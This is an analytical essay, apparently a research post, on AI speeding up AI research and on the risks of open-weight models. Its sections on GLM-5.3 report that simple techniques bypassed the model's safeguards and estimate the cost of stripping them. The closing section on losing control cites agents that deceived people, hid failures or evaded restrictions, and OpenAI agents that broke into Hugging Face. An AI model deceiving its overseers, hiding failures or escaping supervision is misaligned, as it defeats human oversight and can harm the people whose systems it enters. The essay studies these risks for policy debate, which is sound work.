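PostTrainBench gives the agent a goal and a way to measure progress, both of which researchers usually have to find for themselves. Epoch AI tests this part of the job by giving models tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and judging the results by the standard it expects of employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with an average of 65%.

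In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong found that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

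That preference could cause serious damage in a loop where the model judges its own successors. Still, Epoch AI's staff mostly analyse AI and write about it. A model could be mediocre at that work and very good at making training faster, where researchers can measure whether a change worked.

### Faster research inside the laboratories

The best evidence that AI can speed up AI research comes from METR's study of Anthropic, summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal test results, computing budgets, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. It found no obvious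 bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment from AI companies for this work, though the companies give it access to their models. METR's estimate is loose, ranging from roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lorica adds that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

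Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 may instead be a one-off gain that OpenAI had a year earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, when OpenAI began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning and AI agents were too weak to have caused it. METR's account partly fits this explanation, because METR says other factors probably mattered more than AI in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause afterwards. Outsiders can't check the claim about the later period because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it.

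OpenAI used a different measure. In November it published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of the −log *p* penalty from pretraining, so lower is better. As Kaplan notes, it measures the model fresh from pretraining, so it leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability a model gives the right token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and has risen by about 17% a year since.

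This shows that pretraining has sped up, but not that AI caused it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Two years of ordinary human research would then have taken effect at once, along with computing power that was already available. That fits the timing, since OpenAI's president described the model from around March 2026 in much the same way. If gw is right, the steep part of the line mostly reflects catching up, and the line should flatten out.

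Even if AI did cause most of both accelerations, someone with a downloaded model couldn't expect the same result. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models stronger than any open one, large clusters for experiments, years of records of what failed, and the training code. They are also experts, so the same percentage speedup produces more progress for them than it would for an amateur.

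### Can research labour replace computing power?

Many people doubt that recursive self-improvement can go far without a great many chips. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that faster researchers just make the queue for hardware longer. AI can write an experiment in hours instead of days, but running it still takes time on a cluster, electricity and clean data.

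Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much output a mixture of inputs gives. Let *L* be research labour, human or AI, and *K* the computing power available for experiments, both measured relative to a starting level of 1. If they matter equally, the rate of progress is

*R* = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*K*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*.

The number *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At *σ* = 0, every experiment needs a fixed amount of each input, and *R* is the smaller of *L* and *K*. At *σ* = 1, the formula becomes *R* = √(*L* × *K*). The table gives the rate of progress if AI multiplies the labour while the computing power stays the same.

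| *σ* | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

When *σ* is below 1, the rate of progress has an upper limit, however much labour AI supplies. At *σ* = 0.5, that limit is twice the original rate. There is no limit when *σ* is 1 or higher.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses the *σ* = 1 version to work backwards from METR's estimate. Growth in training compute also contributes to progress, so for overall progress to double, researchers would have to find better algorithms perhaps two to three times as fast. Since *R* is proportional to the square root of *L*, that takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up of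 about twelve times, although people are not very good at judging their own speed-up.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the doubling rules out the strictest bottleneck views, which implied that limited computing power would prevent it. The table supports this, because at *σ* = 0.5 no amount of labour could make researchers find better algorithms more than twice as fast, and Cotra estimates a speed-up of two to three times. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck somewhat later, which he always considered more plausible. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, so nobody could discover them with small experiments.

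Kwa (2026) reaches a compatible result from a different number. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time and more code couldn't replace any of the rest of the job. Even with instant coding, a researcher would have time for only twice as many projects and need only twice as much code. Since they produced eight times as much, code must be replacing some other work. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. This assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old code, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. One commenter on Kwa's note says that with AI they can test more product ideas, but find good ones about as often as before.

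Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure *σ* directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They got two contradictory answers. When they measured computing power as a plain quantity, *σ* was well above 1, meaning that labour could replace computing power. They then measured it by how many experiments a laboratory could run at the scale of the best models of the time. Each experiment needed more computing power as those models grew, and on this measure *σ* was close to zero.

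Which estimate is right depends on whether lessons from small models carry over to large ones. If they usually do, the first is closer to the truth, and a clever model with a few chips could learn a good deal. If researchers have to test ideas at full scale, a small group couldn't make progress. The study covers only four companies and about a decade of data, which isn't enough to tell which is the case.

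For someone with few chips, though, even a high *σ* helps less than the table suggests, because AI researchers also run on chips. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips and a group has 100, and each uses half to run AI researchers and half for experiments. The group then has a thousandth of both inputs, so the formula gives it a thousandth of the progress, whatever the value of *σ*. The group would need nearly three years to do what the laboratory does in a day. This exaggerates the difference, because AI researchers running on 50,000 chips will often duplicate one another's work. If progress grows only with the square root of total effort, the group would need about a month to match a day of the laboratory's progress.

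The group only has to get from the open model it downloaded to *T*, the threshold for AGI, even if the laboratory stays ahead. It can copy any method that someone publishes along the way.

### Will later open models be good enough?

In a LessWrong forum post of 24 November, *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argued that current open models pose no threat of recursive self-improvement, because they aren't intelligent enough and can't work for long enough to start improving themselves, and because organisations other than the leading AI companies lack the computing power for the research. danielms considers recursive self-improvement at those leading companies the biggest current problem with AI, and wants governments to stop frontier development without banning open models.

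danielms discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, which is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it. PostTrainBench supports the first claim, at least for the open models of early 2026. The second is right about individuals and small groups, but less so about a state that could spend billions of dollars, or a company like Moonshot that already trains models close to the frontier.

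The claim about intelligence will also go out of date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July as low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If open models stay three to eight months behind, one will match those models by about March 2027, or somewhat later if the July models were still internal. *You can't patch yesterday's AI* (Mcmurchie, 2026) similarly argues that an open equivalent of Claude Fable 5.2 will follow however well Anthropic protects the original, and that better safeguards on later models won't undo the open model's release.

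This dispute recurred at greater length in 2025, after the scenario *AI 2027* described a race to superintelligence in which open models play no part. The LessWrong post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”* objected that if a closed model is frightening in one year, an equally capable open model should be frightening the year after, when anyone can run it without safeguards. One reply was that a year's delay during an intelligence explosion is "so long that it means irrelevance". A defender of the scenario argued that by then, far stronger closed AIs would be working for governments and companies, and would probably find and stop anyone who misused the older ones. *Open Questions On Open Weights* relies on a milder version of this argument when it counts on a six-month warning.

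This reply works only if the closed systems are themselves under control and the intelligence explosion happens. If progress is merely fast, a six-month-old model is still very useful to a bad actor. A commenter also raised an easier route, in which the bad actor does no research. Once laboratories had shown how to train models to reason, others copied the method within months, and one $4,500 training run made a tiny open model competitive with much larger ones at mathematics. The commenter worried that a single good paper might one day show everyone how to turn a mid-sized open model into a "weak AGI". Reasoning was probably unusually easy to add because the models already had the ability and training only had to bring it out, and the $4,500 run improved little besides mathematics.

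If progress at the frontier slowed, open models would probably improve more slowly too, because their developers would have to wait longer for research to copy and strong models to distil from. But according to the 2025 post, a slowdown would also give people more time to misuse existing open models before any stronger system arrives to defend against them.

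## Does the danger depend on the model being AGI?

Many people who work on misuse think AGI is the wrong thing to argue about, because almost every definition of it requires a wide range of abilities, and a crime may take only one or two. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers needs a model that is good at hacking. The danger to the hospital is the same whether or not that model can also follow a film or learn a new job as quickly as a person does.

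In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a study for Harvard's Belfer Center, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) examine which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a first major terrorist attack that relies on AI, whether for hacking or for biological or chemical weapons. They note that AI companies and government testing institutes already treat such an attack as a credible concern, even though there is no agreement that AGI exists.

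### What GLM-5.3 can do

The best recent example is Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained it to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The company held back the weights for two weeks of extra safety testing and then published them.

In September, Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that the company had restricted to selected organisations in April because of the model's hacking ability. Vonk (2026) gives the main numbers in *Open weights, no brakes*. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. On a harder test, which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.2, the previous version, had scored zero.

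A difference of six successes in 410 attempts could easily be luck, so the two models were about equally good at the first task. The rise from zero to 4% probably matters more to a criminal, who could download GLM-5.2 but not Mythos Preview.

The original Anthropic report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), also found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits if people distrust open ones. But outside testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw the model complete 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best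 result the firm has recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar assessment.

GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. Vonk estimates that removing its safeguards altogether would cost about $1,200, but a hacker might not need to do so. At least in hacking, the published model is already dangerous, and a bad actor's modifications would only add to the danger.

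It is much less clear how much harm this has done. More than a month after the release, Lambert claimed that little had changed, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected more incidents, but of a familiar kind. Many serious software flaws then came to light in what people called "Black October", and he became nervous about the claim. He revisits it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) and still largely stands by it.

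Black October is weak evidence in either direction. Defenders also use AI to look for flaws, and each flaw that is reported and fixed leaves one fewer for criminals to use. Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. In an exercise Lambert discusses, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build an attack on the Firefox browser, but a real attacker would still have had to get victims to visit a malicious website.

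### Novices in a laboratory

Biology has an obstacle that hacking doesn't, because somebody has to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted a set of core biology tasks in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly gave about half of them access to AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet.

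About 5% of the AI group (roughly four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group (roughly five people). The trial therefore found no significant benefit from AI. However, the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

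The trial is good evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025 but poor evidence against a moderate one, because so few people finished that it would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. It also didn't test late-2026 models or models trained specifically for biology.

A model could meet the definition of AGI from Hendrycks and colleagues, which leaves out physical skill, and still depend on the same clumsy novice to carry out its instructions. It might be a much better teacher, however, and researchers can measure that in a trial without agreeing on a definition of AGI.

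### Marginal risk

A terrorist can already use textbooks, search engines and older models. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what people could do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this the basis of *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which asks what the existing risk is, how good the existing defences are, and how much worse an open model makes things. In simple terms,

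marginal harm = *n*₁*p*₁*h*₁ − *n*₀*p*₀*h*₀.

Here *n* is the number of attempts in a year, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm from a success. The subscript 1 marks values with the release, and 0 marks values without it.

For a model that people can modify, it is easy to make the wrong comparison. Suppose an attack has these invented chances of success:

| Tool | As published | After modification |
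|---|---|---|
| Best existing open model | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| New open model | 1.5% | 2.4% |

The added risk from the new model is the difference between the two models' success rates after attackers have modified both, which is 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4 percentage points. Comparing the models as published gives 0.1 points, which understates the risk because attackers can modify the new one. Comparing the modified new model with the unmodified old one gives a full point, which overstates the risk because attackers could have modified the old one too. With 500 attempts a year, a 0.4-point increase means two extra successes, or 12 instead of 10. If the new model is so easy to use that the number of attempts also doubles, successes rise from 10 to 24. Tests of a model's ability measure the chance that an attempt succeeds (*p*) but miss any change in the number of attempts (*n*).

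A new model should also be compared with what attackers can actually use, which may be worse than the best model in existence. AsiaOne reports a US government estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems at hacking. GLM-5.3 seems to add little danger if everyone can already misuse those systems, but if their safeguards work, it should be compared with the previous open model, and by that measure it added more.

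### Benefits on the other side

A release also has benefits, some of which reduce risk. On 24 July 2026, a few weeks before GLM-5.3 came out, a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Google and OpenAI signed although they mostly sell closed models, while Anthropic did not.

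The signers argue that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced AI without training it themselves, keep prices down through competition, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They admit that developers can't control weights after release, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They respond that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that outsiders can find and fix problems in a model they can inspect. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They don't mention AGI or the possibility of losing control of an AI system.

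The argument about defenders has some support. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Joshua Saxe, who founded Meta's team for testing AI's hacking abilities, discusses how AI has favoured defenders so far, partly by fixing bugs in bulk. He also expects states to train open models like GLM and Kimi further into cyber weapons. Defenders don't always need open weights, though. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with restricted access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. But Anthropic chose those organisations, and a small software company without that access would have got more from an open model.

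In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, considered open models good enough to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons. He guessed that releasing them would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than keeping them closed and well guarded, mostly because of a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. COVID killed around 30 million people, and he thought such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points gives only 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total requires an increase of about 0.33 points, or some pandemics worse than COVID.

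He nevertheless thought the benefits were probably larger. Open weights let researchers outside the companies retrain models and study their internals, and let the public see what AI can do. Both could lower the chance of an AI takeover, which he put at roughly 30%. He expected perhaps 20% of people to die from a takeover or other AI-related causes. That is about 1.6 billion people, so a year of open releases would have to cut the danger by only one part in 16,000 to save as many lives as would be lost to misuse.

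By the same arithmetic, if open releases made a takeover slightly more likely, for example by helping outsiders build more capable systems, the extra deaths could easily exceed those from misuse. The answer therefore depends on whether open releases slightly raise or lower the chance of a takeover, which nobody has measured. One person replied that safety researchers had barely used the full-size weights of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and mostly worked with much smaller models. If so, developers could provide much of the benefit by publishing only small models. Greenblatt agreed that this was uncertain, but expected researchers to use larger models over time.

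He didn't campaign for such releases, given the likely deaths. He also thought that people mainly worried about a takeover shouldn't campaign against them.

### What laws use instead of AGI

Lawmakers have mostly avoided the term "AGI". They need a rule that a company can check before it starts work, and training compute is much easier to check than whether a model is AGI.

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies such a model counts as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission calls this threshold an indicative criterion for whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk.

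Outsiders often don't know the original figure. If they can't estimate it either, the limit becomes a third of 10^25 operations for a model that the Act classes as a systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. At the prices used earlier for rented chips, reaching those limits would cost about $4.6 million and $46,000 respectively.

**California's SB 1047**, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would initially have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent its model and the derivatives covered by the bill from enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. Newsom objected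 that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as large ones.

Newsom signed a narrower California law, SB 53, a year later. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Someone who makes a small change to another company's model doesn't become a "frontier developer", because the threshold applies to the compute that person used.

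None of these limits covers cheap modifications. Even if the whole $1,200 cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards went on computing time, it would buy only about 9 × 10^20 operations. A third of Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Kimi K2.5, a comparable open model, is more than 2,000 times as much.

| Modification of a leading open model | Operations | EU guidelines | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
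|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scaffold | None | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards | 9 × 10^20 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Everything an individual can buy for $20,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | About 3.3 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The table shows whether the person making the change would take on a model developer's duties. Composer 2.5 falls outside SB 1047, even though Cursor trained it heavily, because Kimi K2.5 was too small to be a covered model. It falls outside SB 53 because the original and added training together used about 4 × 10^25 operations, which is below the limit. These figures assume that Cursor added 85% of the total compute and that Moonshot's original training was the other 15%.

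GLM-5.3 is another awkward case because Z.ai improved it through post-training alone. If an outsider could do the same with less than a third of the original compute, they could raise a model's score on Anthropic's harder test from zero to 4% without counting as a new provider in Europe.

Compute limits are still useful for deciding which companies must write documentation and report accidents, and they spare hobbyists from duties meant for large developers. They can do little about a terrorist, who would ignore those duties wherever the limit was set. The useful time to act is before the original developer publishes the weights, when testing what the model can do after modification could still change the decision to publish.

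Some newer rules move in that direction. SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish their thresholds for judging whether a model could cause a catastrophe. It defines catastrophic risk by the result, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, evaluators should match the elicitation skills that misusers could realistically have. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* goes further with its worst-case tests.

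SB 53 contains a version of marginal risk. It excludes harm from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly capable AI model). A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous release by pointing to an earlier open model that was nearly as dangerous.

Capability tests are expensive, their results depend on the evaluators' skill, and someone has to decide how much help to a novice is too much. But they would flag a narrow model with one very dangerous ability, and a test for AGI would not.

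### Losing control

The argument for ignoring whether a model is AGI is weaker when the danger is a system that people can no longer stop. Such a system would have to obtain computing power, avoid detection, keep working for months without help, and respond to attempts to shut it down. A model that is excellent at hacking but very bad at one of these tasks would probably fail.

Suppose success requires five abilities, and a model has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of four and a 1% chance at the fifth. Its overall chance is 0.9^4 × 0.01, or about 0.7%. Training it to be 99% reliable at hacking, one of its strengths, barely changes that. Raising the weak ability to 90% increases the overall chance to 59%. Breadth matters here in a way it doesn't for a single break-in, so definitions of AGI that require breadth, such as the one from Hendrycks and colleagues, are relevant to this danger.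 Aguirre's warning about releasing AGI, as he defines it, also concerns broadly capable systems.

The evidence so far fits the distinction fairly well. AsiaOne, citing a Reuters count, reports at least 20 studies in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions, but says no evidence was found that any agent had escaped its operators' control. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face in July, before anyone at the company had declared AGI, so a system can temporarily escape supervision without being AGI under most definitions. OpenAI could shut its agents down, but the developer of an open model cannot shut down other people's copies.

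The point at which people lose control of an AI system may not match any definition of AGI exactly. A system that took five times as long as people to learn new games would fail ARC Prize's standard, but thousands of copies working together might still be impossible to stop. A system that earned $100 billion in profit would meet another definition of AGI, but could be harmless.

Greenblatt thought open release would probably become harmful once a model could make progress in AI algorithms about 1.5 times as fast, or could survive and copy itself without human help. Cotra's estimate for Anthropic, two to three times as fast, is already above the 1.5 threshold, although an equally capable open model might not speed up its users' research as much. In 2025, Greenblatt guessed that large companies and governments probably wouldn't want to publish weights at that level. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3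 after a two-week delay, despite the model's hacking ability, is a reason to doubt that.
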